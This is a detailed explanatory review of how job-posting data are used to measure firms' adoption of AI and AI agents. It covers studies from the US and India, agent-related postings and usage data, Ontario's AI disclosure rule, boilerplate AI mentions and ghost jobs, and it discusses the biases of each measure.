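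These results make it more plausible that AI postings indicate adoption, because the postings appeared where AI could do more of the work. They don't test the link directly, since the researchers had no separate record of which establishments used AI. The Felten exposure index accounted for under 3% of the variation in the growth of AI postings, and an establishment's full mix of occupations for only about 10%. In *AI and jobs*, a review of this research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that exposure indices measure whether AI could do a task but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how soon a firm adopts it.

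Acemoglu and colleagues found no detectable relation between AI exposure and employment in whole industries, or between exposure and either employment or wages in whole occupations. They attribute this to AI still being too small to matter at that scale. They roughly estimate that the kind of AI adoption they studied reduced non-AI hiring in finance by about 1% between 2010 and 2018. Their industry data ended in 2016, so it missed two years in which AI hiring grew quickly. Hiring at more exposed establishments fell relative to less exposed ones, but workers whom one establishment did not hire may have found jobs at another.

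### The same method in India

*AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to India's largest jobs website, which had about 60% of the country's online job postings. The website provided a random 80% of its postings from 2010 to 2019, including 15.5 million in services. Using the same narrow list of AI skills, the paper found that the AI share of postings rose from 0.37% in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019. AI hiring was concentrated in large firms. The 14 largest employers on the site placed 10% of all postings but 31% of AI postings.

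For their main estimates, they left out technology and education employers, for much the same reason as in the US study, and compared 2010–12 with 2017–19 at about 22,000 establishments. They used the Webb index as an instrument, first estimating how much AI hiring an establishment's exposure predicted and then relating only that predicted part to its other hiring. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 1.9% more AI postings. Each 1% of extra growth in AI postings reduced the growth of other postings by 3.6 percentage points and the growth of pay offers by 2.6 points. Postings for managers and professionals were the most affected, while those for clerks and sales staff increased.

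Copestake and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on total hiring or employment across whole districts, which resembles the US result. Their explanation is that either new firms or AI producers in the same district may have hired more people, or AI hiring may still have been too small to affect the wider economy.

The 3.6-point estimate depends heavily on the specialist-hiring assumption. Multiplying the two steps together shows that one standard deviation more exposure went with about 7% less growth in other postings, close to the 6.7% in the United States on the same index with similar controls. But the instrument attributes all of this 7% to a 1.9% increase in AI postings. If some exposed firms bought AI from a supplier and cut other hiring without recruiting specialists, the calculation would wrongly attribute those cuts to the few specialists other firms recruited. The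 relation between exposure and other hiring would still hold, but 3.6 would be too high as an estimate of what each AI posting represents.

Copestake and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could adopt AI without hiring, by using consultants, contracting the work out or retraining its own staff. They defend using job postings by citing a 2019 McKinsey Global Institute survey of around 2,000 companies, in which external hiring was the main way of acquiring AI skills and most companies had built their AI capabilities in-house. They add that a firm contracting the work out would still need someone with relevant skills to oversee it. This was a reasonable case for 2010 to 2019, but the survey predates ChatGPT by more than three years and may not reflect how firms adopt AI now.

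### When firms rent AI

A firm is less likely to leave a trace in its job postings if it subscribes to a chatbot or coding assistant instead of building its own system. The supplier employs the people who train, run and update the model, and the customer only has to give its staff accounts.

In a footnote to their model, Acemoglu and colleagues say that if establishments can replace in-house AI workers with outsourced ones, postings may understate the use of AI, and the estimated effects may be too small. This was a caveat for machine learning in the 2010s, but it probably describes the usual case for generative AI, as the survey answers from North Carolina suggest.

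The resulting error is probably largest among small firms and outside the technology sector, where fewer firms have engineers who could build a system. The error can also change over time. If a retailer needs six engineers to maintain its own forecasting system but only one after switching to a subscription, its AI hiring will fall even if it uses AI more than before. A decline in specialist postings could therefore mean that firms are giving up on AI or that AI has become easier to buy.

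The list of 33 skills is also out of date. It includes "AI chatbot" but has no term for large language models, prompts or any current product. A job posting for someone to connect a language model to a company's customer records might not match any skill on the list.

Researchers have adapted the method in two ways. One is to look for ordinary jobs whose advertisements name a generative AI tool, as *Organizational Technology Ladders* does. The other is to keep looking for specialists, but in a different job. A firm that rents a language model may not need anyone to train it, but it may need someone to connect it to the firm's documents, software and procedures. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this person a "GenAI integrator". They compare the term with "robot integrator", which Acemoglu and Restrepo used for companies that install, program and maintain robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the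 presence of these companies in an area as a sign that local firms used robots.

### Finding firms that integrate generative AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 198.8 million US job postings from September 2021 to March 2025. The data came from Revelio Labs, which also collects LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could follow employment at the same firms. The figures here are from the paper's May 2026 version.

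They identified integrator postings in two steps. A keyword search for terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "prompt engineering" found 603,152 postings, or 0.30% of the total. They then used a language model to keep only those in which the employer wanted someone to implement or operate generative AI in the firm's own work, which left 131,845 postings, or 0.066% of the total. A study that counted every mention of generative AI would have found more than four times as many postings.

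Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it has ever posted at least one integrator job. By this rule, 10,433 of 281,111 firms had adopted generative AI by March 2025. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but employed 16% of the workers, averaging 546 employees against 108 at the other firms. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator job. The number rose to 456 in August 2023 and 574 in March 2025.

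Some of these firms may be suppliers of AI. More than half of the adopters were in information or professional services, broadly the sectors that the US and Indian studies left out for that reason. The researchers told the language model to exclude AI producers, but they found jobs that involved integrating AI for clients in some of the results they read. They kept these jobs, reasoning that a firm selling this service has probably adopted AI too. That is plausible, but it means some postings record a client's adoption under the supplier's name.

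Unlike the earlier studies, this one checked its measure against a separate source, 18.3 million descriptions that workers had written of their own jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI terms rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopting firms and by about 0.7 points at other firms. The measure seems to distinguish firms where more people work with AI, although some of the increase may come from the integrators describing their own jobs. Mentions at the other firms nearly doubled from a base of 0.8%, so some of them were evidently using generative AI too.

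### What happened to junior jobs

The study's main conclusion is that junior employment fell at adopting firms relative to other firms from the first quarter of 2023, by about 9% after six quarters. It had followed similar trends at both groups of firms from 2015 to 2022. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Most of it came from slower hiring, since junior workers at adopting firms also became less likely to leave. Senior employment continued to grow faster at adopting firms, with no break in the trend.

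This comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it posted its first integrator job in 2025. The decline in junior employment therefore began before many of these firms had advertised for anyone to introduce generative AI, which raises a question about what the measure captures. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms reduced junior hiring because they expected to automate the work later, but they say their data cannot test this directly. Alternatively, the firms that later hired integrators may have had something else in common, such as greater sensitivity to rising interest rates. The researchers tested for that sensitivity and found no evidence of it.

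They also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator posting. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the eight quarters before the posting, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is stronger evidence that the posting marks a real change at the firm, though the posting date only approximates the date of adoption because a firm may start using AI well before or after it advertises.

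The result may not apply to other ways of adopting AI. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast the fall in junior hiring in the United States with evidence from Denmark, where the effects on workers were below 1%. The Danish study that Hosseini and Lichtinger discuss measured adoption by asking workers whether they used generative AI. The definitions of adoption therefore differ, as do the labour markets. A firm that pays an engineer to build AI into its procedures has probably planned to reorganise some of its work, but a firm whose employees use a chatbot to draft emails may have no such plan.

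### Which kinds of adoption each method can detect

Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their measure misses "silent" adoption, in which employees use generative AI but the firm does not integrate it. They expect to misclassify adopters as non-adopters more often than the reverse, which would tend to make their estimated effects too small. The 3.7% is therefore better read as the share of firms that advertised for help with integrating generative AI than as the share that used it.

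The table compares the three kinds of posting that researchers have used.

| How the firm adopts AI | AI specialist postings | Integrator postings | AI tools named in ordinary postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires engineers to build its own models | Yes | Only for generative AI | Not usually |
| Hires someone to connect a rented language model to its systems | Only if the advertisement uses a listed term | Yes | Not usually |
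| Subscribes to a tool and expects new recruits to know it | No | No | Yes, if the advertisement says so |
| Retrains or reassigns its own staff | No | No | Only when it next recruits |
| Pays a consultancy to build a system | At the consultancy, if anywhere | At the consultancy, if anywhere | Only when it next recruits |
| Has employees who use chatbots on their own initiative | No | No | Rarely |

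Searching ordinary job postings for the names of AI tools can reveal firms that use AI without creating AI jobs, but only if those firms are recruiting. A ten-person accountancy practice that hires nobody for two years will not appear in the data for that period, however much it uses AI.

All three methods can also count firms that have not adopted AI. An employer may advertise for an integrator, fail to find one and abandon the plan. Under Hosseini and Lichtinger's rule, it would still count as an adopter, because one posting is enough and nothing the firm does later removes it from the list. The rule also treats a company that advertised for one integrator in 2023 the same as one that advertised for two hundred.

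## What do postings show about the spread of AI agents?

US job postings that mention AI agents roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, according to Lightcast. Most were for engineers who would build agents, so they are better evidence of companies developing agents than of how many companies use them.

### Lightcast's figures

Lightcast found agentic skills in 0.06% of US job postings in 2024 and 0.23% in 2025. *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, a Lightcast article by Hatton and Lowney, puts the 2025 total at more than 86,000 postings, which is 9% of the US postings that list any AI skill.

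The chat tools in Lightcast's agent cluster, such as ChatGPT, grew much more slowly than the rest. Stanford HAI gives the number of US postings for the ten most common terms:

| Term | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agentic AI | 151 | 16,541 | 110 |
| AI agents | 1,310 | 15,217 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 5,535 | 14,376 | 2.6 |
| Conversational AI | 5,430 | 6,976 | 1.3 |
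| Microsoft Copilot | 1,416 | 6,395 | 4.5 |
| Multi-agent systems | 1,635 | 5,461 | 3.3 |
| Chatbot | 2,316 | 4,596 | 2.0 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 4,294 | 22 |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | 549 | 3,366 | 6.1 |
| Agentic systems | 192 | 2,850 | 15 |

Six of these terms clearly concern agents, counting Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building them. Mentions of the six rose from about 4,000 to 47,700, nearly twelvefold, while mentions of the four chat terms only doubled. The cluster total therefore understates how fast agent terms spread and overstates how common they were in 2025. The six terms appeared in at most about 0.12% of US postings, a figure that assumes no posting used more than one of them.

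Lightcast argues that when new AI skills appear in listings, the technology "has moved from curiosity to infrastructure". But an employer that advertises for its first agent engineer may still be experimenting. Lightcast also has a commercial reason to interpret postings this way, since it sells posting data and ends the article by offering clients custom research.

### Australia and Europe

In Australia, mentions of agentic AI in SEEK's job advertisements rose 199.2% in the year to September 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*. This was the fastest growth of any AI category in SEEK's report. Mentions of generative AI rose 31.3%. Of all advertisements, 2.4% asked for some AI skill. The article doesn't give the number of advertisements that mention agentic AI, so the growth rate doesn't show how common they are.

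SEEK says its New Zealand AI gauge counts job advertisements that contain certain terms, and that it adds new terms as they become relevant. It also reports a jump in agentic terms over the past year, but some of that increase could come from the added terms.

Recent European figures don't separate agents from other AI. Indeed Hiring Lab's 2026 study of job titles covered five European countries, but it grouped "AI Engineer (Autonomous Agents)" with every other kind of AI engineer. Stanford HAI's figures for individual countries also cover AI skills as a whole.

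### Builders and users

Firms may want two kinds of workers for agents. Builders design agents, connect them to a company's data and software, and test them. Users give agents work and check the results. For example, a paralegal might review a contract that an agent drafted.

Most of the agentic postings in Lightcast's data are for people who build agents. Hatton and Lowney report that engineering jobs, including AI engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers, are the most common, and that six of the top ten occupations are technical. The median advertised salary was $153,000, compared with $141,000 for AI postings in general and $125,000 for IT postings. Few employers had created new titles such as "AI orchestrator". Hatton and Lowney note that hiring for generative AI also began in engineering before it spread to marketing and operations, so more postings for people who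 use agents may follow.

Agentic postings also come disproportionately from large companies. The Fortune 1000, the 1,000 largest US companies by revenue, placed about 30% of agentic postings but only 12% of all postings. This implies that about 0.58% of their postings mentioned agentic skills, compared with 0.18% at all other employers. The largest 100 companies placed about 13% of agentic postings, an average of roughly 110 each, while the other 900 averaged about 16.

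Some of these companies sell agents. Amazon and Microsoft were among the ten employers with the most agentic postings, and Hatton and Lowney note that consultancies such as KPMG and Accenture are building agents to sell as well as to use. AI laboratories also recruit engineers to install their systems at customers' premises. A consultancy's postings don't show how many clients use its agents, and a software company might hire many engineers to build an agent that doesn't sell. Agentic postings therefore mainly measure early projects and the supply of agents.

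Demand for workers who use agents is harder to find because employers often don't say which kind of AI they mean. An advertisement for a programmer who will spend all day supervising a coding agent may ask only for experience with "AI tools". *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* searched for such phrases in the postings of public companies and found that employers expected AI use in 2.3% of them. That is ten times Lightcast's share for agents, but the samples differ, and there is no way to tell how many of those employers had agents in mind.

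### Why mentions can grow faster than use

The number of postings that mention agents depends on how many jobs involve them and on how often employers use the word:

mentions = postings for jobs involving agents × share of those postings that name agents.

Suppose employers post 1,000 jobs involving agents in the first year and mention agents in 10% of the postings, or 100. In the second year they post 2,000 such jobs and, because the term has become fashionable, mention agents in 40% of them, or 800. Mentions have risen eightfold, but the number of jobs has only doubled. A few years later employers post 10,000 such jobs, but agents are so ordinary that only 5% of the postings, or 500, mention them. Mentions have fallen since the second year, even though the number of jobs has grown fivefold.

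Lightcast's 2025 data look like the early part of this cycle. "Agentic AI" appeared in 110 times as many postings as the year before, while "multi-agent systems", a term computer scientists have used for decades, appeared in about three times as many. The technologies overlap, so much of the difference probably comes from employers adopting a new phrase.

Some employers also use AI terms without a clear plan. Indeed Hiring Lab examined the words around AI mentions in several hundred thousand postings to distinguish requests for people to build AI from shallow mentions with no clear use. *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (Axios, 2026) cites Indeed's research that about a quarter of postings that mentioned AI did so performatively. Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, told Axios that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI". Indeed's figure covers AI in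 general, so the proportion for agents could be higher or lower.

Later in the cycle, employers stop mentioning a tool because they assume everyone can use it. Hatton and Lowney give the example of email, which was once a valuable skill and now rarely needs a mention. Their counterexample is social media, which began as a skill within marketing jobs and later produced its own job title, the social media manager. Agentic postings will eventually fall as use rises if agents follow the same path as email, but could keep growing for many years if they follow that of social media.

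Stanford HAI's counts, which come from Lightcast, show that postings mentioning "ChatGPT" rose from 5,535 to 14,376 and that those mentioning "chatbot" doubled. Their shares of the mentions within the agent cluster fell, from 25% to 16% for ChatGPT and from 11% to 5% for chatbots, because the newer terms grew faster. Hatton and Lowney write that postings mentioning the two terms have already decreased, and the same claim appears on another Lightcast page, but only the shares decreased. These terms are therefore not yet an example of a tool becoming too ordinary to mention.

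Product names may also replace the general term. In SEEK's data, mentions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rose 274% in one quarter, and mentions of Google's Gemini rose 156%. Dynamic Business advises employers to name the tool instead of the category. If they do, a search for "agentic" will miss an advertisement for someone with experience in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Surveys and usage data

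Other sources measure the use of agents more directly. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at about 22%.

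Use within organisations was much narrower than these figures might suggest. Only 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in information technology, the leading function. Among technology companies, 31% were scaling them in software engineering. In the 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI republished, about two-thirds or more of respondents reported not using agents even in the functions that used them most.

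Both the survey and the postings show large organisations and technical functions leading in the spread of agents. They show different rates of growth, partly because they measure different things. A bank that was already scaling agents in 2025 and hired fifty more engineers in 2026 would add fifty postings but leave the survey figure unchanged. The survey results also depend on what respondents know about their organisation and what they consider "scaling", and McKinsey advises companies on AI.

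Usage data show a far steeper increase. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and records how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the models process. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* counted a model's response as agentic if it ended with a call to an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database. Agentic responses rose from 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. Total use also grew, so the number of agentic tokens rose about 200-fold.

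| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| US postings with agentic skills (Lightcast) | 0.06% in 2024 | 0.23% in 2025 |
| Large organisations scaling agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 27% in 2025 | 40% in 2026 |
| Agentic share of OpenRouter tokens (*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*) | 8.5% in September 2025 | 76.8% in September 2026 |
| Agentic tokens on OpenRouter (same source) | 1.8 trillion in September 2025 | 371 trillion in September 2026 |

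A 200-fold rise in tokens may overstate the growth in agents' useful work, because agents use many tokens to read files, try things and check results. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, the average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and the average coding request 61,000, compared with 9,500 for other tasks. Spending also grew more slowly than token use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the price paid per agentic token on OpenRouter fell while the volume rose.

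OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token use, and its customers may not be typical. The agentic share reached 15.4% in May 2025 and fell to 8.5% the next month, which suggests that a few heavy users could move the figure at that time. They are much less likely to explain the later rise, because the share increased every month for a year while total volume grew more than twentyfold.

The timing of the increase in postings makes them hard to use as a gauge of agent use. Lightcast's fourfold increase came in 2025, when OpenRouter processed about 18 trillion agentic tokens over the whole year. In September 2026 alone, it processed twenty times as many. The postings may have been an early sign of this growth, if employers hired builders in 2025 whose agents came into use in 2026. Or employers may have started using the vocabulary first, and the later growth in use came mostly from better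 models and ready-made tools. The two series don't show which explanation is right.

### More jobs or fewer?

Agents can increase or reduce the total number of job postings. For example, the insurer that uses agents to settle simple claims might normally advertise for 200 claims handlers a year. In the first year of the project, it also advertises for ten engineers and five people to review the agents' decisions, so its postings rise to 215. In the second year, the agents start settling claims, and the insurer advertises for two more engineers, five more reviewers and only 120 handlers. Its total postings fall to 127, and its agentic postings fall from 15 to 7 even though the agents are now in use.

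The insurer's postings could also rise in the longer run. If agents make claims cheaper to settle, it may lower its premiums, win customers and need more handlers for the difficult claims. A change in total postings is the sum of these effects, so it can't show which of them occurred. The pattern across occupations is more informative:

| If the main cause is | Jobs whose tasks agents can do | Jobs building or supervising agents | Jobs agents cannot do |
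|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replacing workers | Fall, mostly at firms that deploy agents | Rise, at least at first | Change little |
| Agents making workers more productive, with strong demand for the output | Rise, and more advertisements ask for AI skills | Rise | Change little or rise |
| A weak economy | Fall, including at firms without agents | Change little or fall | Fall |

SEEK's September 2026 figures fit the first row fairly well. Ads for easily automated jobs fell 12.5% in a year, compared with 5.7% for jobs in the middle and 2.4% for jobs that are hard to automate, such as trade work. In October, ads mentioning AI skills were up 72.6% from a year earlier, while ads overall were down 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. But SEEK's categories cover automation in general, and the figures don't show which employers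 had deployed agents.

A weak economy can also affect some occupations more than others. Brookings reviews research by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that US postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They argue that rising interest rates fit this timing better than AI does. The same objection applies to any comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations that doesn't check when their postings began to diverge.

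Exposure to AI agents does not necessarily reduce hiring. Coding is one of the main uses of agents, yet software development postings on Indeed rose 14% in the year to April 2026, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). Tinkoff and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. Such organisations may hire more developers while their software suppliers hire fewer, in which case agents would change which companies post developer jobs as well as the total number of postings.

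*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* compared firms directly, using 34.8 million postings from 1,784 US public companies. The researchers had no record of which companies used agents, so they inferred exposure from share prices. For each company they estimated

weekly share return = constant + β × growth in agentic tokens + effect of the whole market + remainder,

over 26 weeks. A high β means that the company's shares tended to do well in weeks when agent use on OpenRouter grew quickly. One standard deviation more exposure went with 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% over nine. Exposure to AI use in general had no such relation once the researchers accounted for agents.

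They also used the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 as a test. Before the release, postings followed similar trends at companies with high and low exposure. Over the following six months, postings grew 4.7% less for each standard deviation of exposure, and the gap remained when they compared postings for the same occupation. In a version of the test that also accounted for general AI exposure, the effect was close to zero for senior jobs and about 4.5% for the rest. This resembles Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior jobs fell at firms that hired people to integrate generative AI.

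The study also found that postings which expected workers to use AI tools changed little, while other postings grew about 5% less. This could mean that agents complement workers who know how to use them. The same pattern could also appear if exposed companies added "AI tools" to advertisements for jobs they already offered, because those postings would then count as ones that expected AI use.

The main weakness is the measure of exposure. A high β could belong to a company that uses agents, one that sells them, or one whose shares moved with agent use by coincidence during those 26 weeks. Consumer durables had the highest average exposure of ten industries, whereas McKinsey's respondents reported the most use of agents in technology and media. Companies with a higher β were more likely to mention agents in later financial reports, by 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of β,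 against an average of 5.5%. The measure therefore contains some information about agents but is very noisy. Three published scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI were also poor predictors of changes in a company's postings. If agents were just replacing the tasks that these scores identify, the scores should have predicted those changes better.

Payroll records provide a check that doesn't depend on the wording of advertisements. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, which matches the weakness in postings for less senior jobs. Agents are unlikely to have started the gap, though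 they may have widened it, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented it in August 2025, before the release of Claude Code 2.0 and most of the growth in agentic tokens.

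## What can make the counts change when AI use has not?

The wording of job advertisements can change for reasons unrelated to how much employers use AI. In Ontario, Canada, the share of postings that mention AI tripled in seven months, mostly because of a new law. Counts can also change because different advertisements have entered the data, or because employers have cut back on other hiring.

### Ontario's disclosure rule

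Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in their public job postings any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. A single sentence is enough, according to the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, and the legal definition of AI covers simple systems as well as complex ones. If a supermarket ranks applications with such a system, its advertisement for a cashier must mention AI, even though the cashier will not use it.

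Indeed's tracker searches the whole text of a posting for AI terms, so it counts a cashier's job if the posting contains one. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. In the rest of Canada, it rose from 4% to 12%.

Comparing Ontario with the rest of Canada understates the effect of Ontario's law, because the law changed postings in other provinces too. It doesn't cover work done outside Ontario, but large retailers added the disclosure to their advertisements elsewhere in Canada, presumably because one template is easier to manage than two. Ontario's share rose by 19 percentage points and the rest of Canada's by 8. Subtracting the second change from the first, a common way to estimate a law's effect, would give 11 points. Comparing growth rates would be even more misleading, because the share roughly tripled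 in both places and the law would seem to have had almost no effect.

Other countries make a better comparison. Indeed also tracks the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and six other European countries, where the average share was 7% in May and had risen only gradually. The share had not risen by more than 4 points since October in any of them. If Ontario's share would have risen by 4 points without the law, to 13%, the law accounts for the other 15 points. More than half of the Ontario postings that mentioned AI in May would then have done so only because of the law. By the same reasoning, the law added at least 4 points in the rest of Canada.

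The pattern across occupations also suggests that the increase came from disclosure, not demand for AI skills. The share rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracks, by a median of 18 points. Technology jobs should have led the increase if employers had suddenly wanted more AI skills, but their share rose by about the average, and the share in pharmacy, retail, personal care and home health rose by more. The share hardly changed in beauty, dental and veterinary jobs, probably because many salons and clinics have fewer than 25 employees and little need for recruiting software.

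Some employers added the disclosure before the law came into force, so measuring the change from December 2025 would miss part of it. This is a reason to start from October.

The 28% suggests that many Ontario employers use AI in recruitment. Indeed Hiring Lab thinks it understates how many, because small firms are exempt and some others haven't complied. But the increase mostly measures disclosure, because a company that had used AI to sort applications since 2023 would have started to mention it only in 2026. A few of the new mentions may come from employers that don't use AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario clarifies job posting rules with new guidelines* quotes a YMCA manager whose postings state that staff read applications without AI, and a keyword search would count those postings.

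The best correction is to delete the disclosure sentence before searching for AI terms. Employers tend to use similar wording, so this is feasible, but a filter would have to recognise many versions in English and French. Searching only job titles would also avoid the problem. A researcher who has only the published percentages can leave Canada out of international comparisons from late 2025 onwards.

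### What employers mean when they mention AI

Recruiting notices were already affecting the counts in the United States, where no national law required them. A study by Indeed Hiring Lab examined the context of AI mentions in US postings from July 2024 to June 2025. The researchers searched for 591 keywords, including "deep learning", "agentic AI" and "vibe coding", and extracted the words around each match. They then used topic modelling, a technique that groups passages with similar language, to identify 27 themes, which they merged into five categories. They assigned each posting to the category it fitted best, or to none if it had no clear theme.

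About 52% of the postings were mainly about building AI or using it directly. Another 13.6% were about AI recruiting tools, such as a restaurant's automated text-messaging service for applicants. Roughly 25% had no clear theme. Some of these called the employer an "AI-first company" or asked for "familiarity with AI" without saying what the AI would be used for. The rest were about computer systems, customer services such as chatbots, and software that matches truck drivers with loads.

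The share of mentions in each category varied greatly between occupations. In food preparation, 95% of AI mentions were about recruiting, as were around 70% in nursing and medical technician jobs. In marketing, management, and arts and entertainment, more than 60% were about building or using AI. A ranking of occupations by raw AI mentions could therefore place a job with an automated application form above one in which people work with AI every day.

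The percentages are approximate. A posting for an engineer could describe real AI work and contain a recruiting notice, but the method put each posting in only one category. Hospitals' advertisements share so much language that the method put some mentions of patient care under recruiting. The 25% without a clear theme probably includes some real requirements, since an employer that asks for familiarity with AI may well expect the new recruit to use it, so the figure is too high as an estimate of empty mentions within that group. The 52% combines builders and users, who represent different kinds of adoption.

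Even so, the study gives a rough idea of how much to discount a keyword count. Indeed's tracker found AI terms in 4.2% of US postings in December 2025. If 52% of those concerned building or using AI, they would make up about 2.2% of US postings. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different periods and the keyword lists may differ. The same discount would be wrong for Ontario in 2026.

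Boilerplate mentions of AI inflate the count of AI postings, and they exaggerate growth if more employers adopt them each year. Researchers can correct for this by searching only the duties and requirements, or by deleting sentences that appear word for word in all of an employer's postings. A sentence that is the same for an accountant and a driver probably contains little information about either job. Both corrections can remove useful text, such as an AI company's request that every recruit use its own model. Classifying a sample of mentions by hand shows whether a correction is too strict.

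### Which jobs reach the data

Job posting counts miss jobs that employers never advertise online, and even perfect classification can't correct for this. The share of jobs missed this way has been falling. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) reports that Canadian employers used online job boards for 67% of their vacancies in 2015 and 79% in 2024. In the United States, postings on Indeed grew by 112% between January 2015 and January 2020, while official job openings grew by 35%, so the number of Indeed postings per official opening rose by 57%. Some of that rise may have come from Indeed becoming more popular relative to other sites, but whatever the cause, much of the growth in postings did not come from growth in job openings.

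Many hires also involve no recorded vacancy. *Job postings aren't jobs* cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues, who found that establishments with no vacancies at the end of a month accounted for more than 40% of hires in the next month. This may partly be because firms often recruit without postings, as the article infers, but a month-end survey also misses jobs that open and fill within the month, which a job site would have recorded.

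Online postings overrepresent skilled jobs. Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, estimated that employers posted 60% to 70% of US openings online, but 80% to 90% of those that required at least a bachelor's degree. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared Lightcast's postings with official statistics and found that the postings were concentrated in higher-skill occupations and industries, but that this imbalance stayed fairly stable over time. A stable imbalance distorts the level of the AI share of postings more than its trend.

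Suppose there are 100 openings for graduates, 10 of them in AI, and 200 other openings, 2 of them in AI. The true AI share is 12 out of 300, or 4%. If employers post online 85% of the graduate jobs and 55% of the others, the data will contain 195 postings, of which about 9.6 are for AI jobs. The measured share is 4.9%, nearly a quarter higher than the true share.

Researchers can correct this by weighting each occupation by its true size:

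corrected AI share = sum over occupations of (occupation's share of all openings × AI share of its postings).

In the example this gives ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 1%, or 4%. The correction assumes that jobs posted online resemble other jobs in the same occupation. It also requires an independent count of vacancies in each occupation. The main US vacancy survey publishes figures by industry, so researchers usually have to use each occupation's share of employment instead, which gives too little weight to occupations with high turnover.

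Both tests of representativeness are old. Online recruitment has spread since 2014, so postings probably miss fewer jobs now, and the imbalance may be smaller. But if restaurants and builders moved their recruitment online after 2015, they would have added many postings that rarely mention AI, and the AI share of postings would have grown more slowly than AI hiring did.

Large employers can also distort the counts, because one human resources department may write the standard text for thousands of postings. If a retailer with 2,000 of a country's 100,000 postings adds a sentence about AI to its template, the AI share rises by 2 percentage points overnight. The Ontario retailers added such a sentence to their postings in other provinces too. A sudden increase may therefore reflect decisions by a few employers, and repeating the calculation without the largest ones helps check for this.

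### Ghost jobs

A ghost job is a posting that the employer does not intend to fill soon, or at all. Employers may post one to collect candidates for later, learn what salaries people expect, or appear to be growing. *"Ghost" Job Postings* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, adds causes that involve no deception. An employer's plans may change, or another job board may copy an advertisement and leave it up after the employer removes the original. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, quotes the view that outdated listings of this kind are one of the main causes of ghost jobs.

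There are no official statistics on ghost jobs, and published estimates vary partly because they measure different things. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) used 269,347 applicants' reviews of job interviews from Glassdoor, a website where people review employers. Ng had ChatGPT label 2,000 of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, then trained a smaller language model on those labels and applied it to the rest. The model flagged 21% of the reviews, while a list of keywords flagged 1.6%.

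Ng prefers the 21% estimate, partly because it is closer to an industry expert's figure of 50%. But the expert's figure was the share of postings that don't lead to a hire, which includes real jobs that employers failed to fill. More seriously, the model flagged 74.8% of all negative reviews, so it may have detected unhappy applicants as much as ghost jobs. The sample also leaves out postings where the employer interviewed no one, which would make the estimate too low.

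Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, reached a similar figure using a different method. According to Entrepreneur's *'More Soul-Crushing Than Ever'*, its internal data showed that around 20% of the postings on its platform were ghost jobs and that about 15% of its clients posted them regularly. Greenhouse can tell better than Glassdoor whether a client filled a job, but a genuine opening can also go unfilled. The Congressional Research Service warns that the companies behind such estimates sell hiring services and don't always explain their methods. The best estimate available is about a fifth of postings, but the evidence for it is weak.

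Other well-known figures are shares of employers rather than of postings. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 40% of employers said that in one year they had advertised at least one job they didn't intend to fill. If 100 employers each posted 20 advertisements, and 40 of those employers had one ghost job among their 20, only 2% of the postings would be for ghost jobs.

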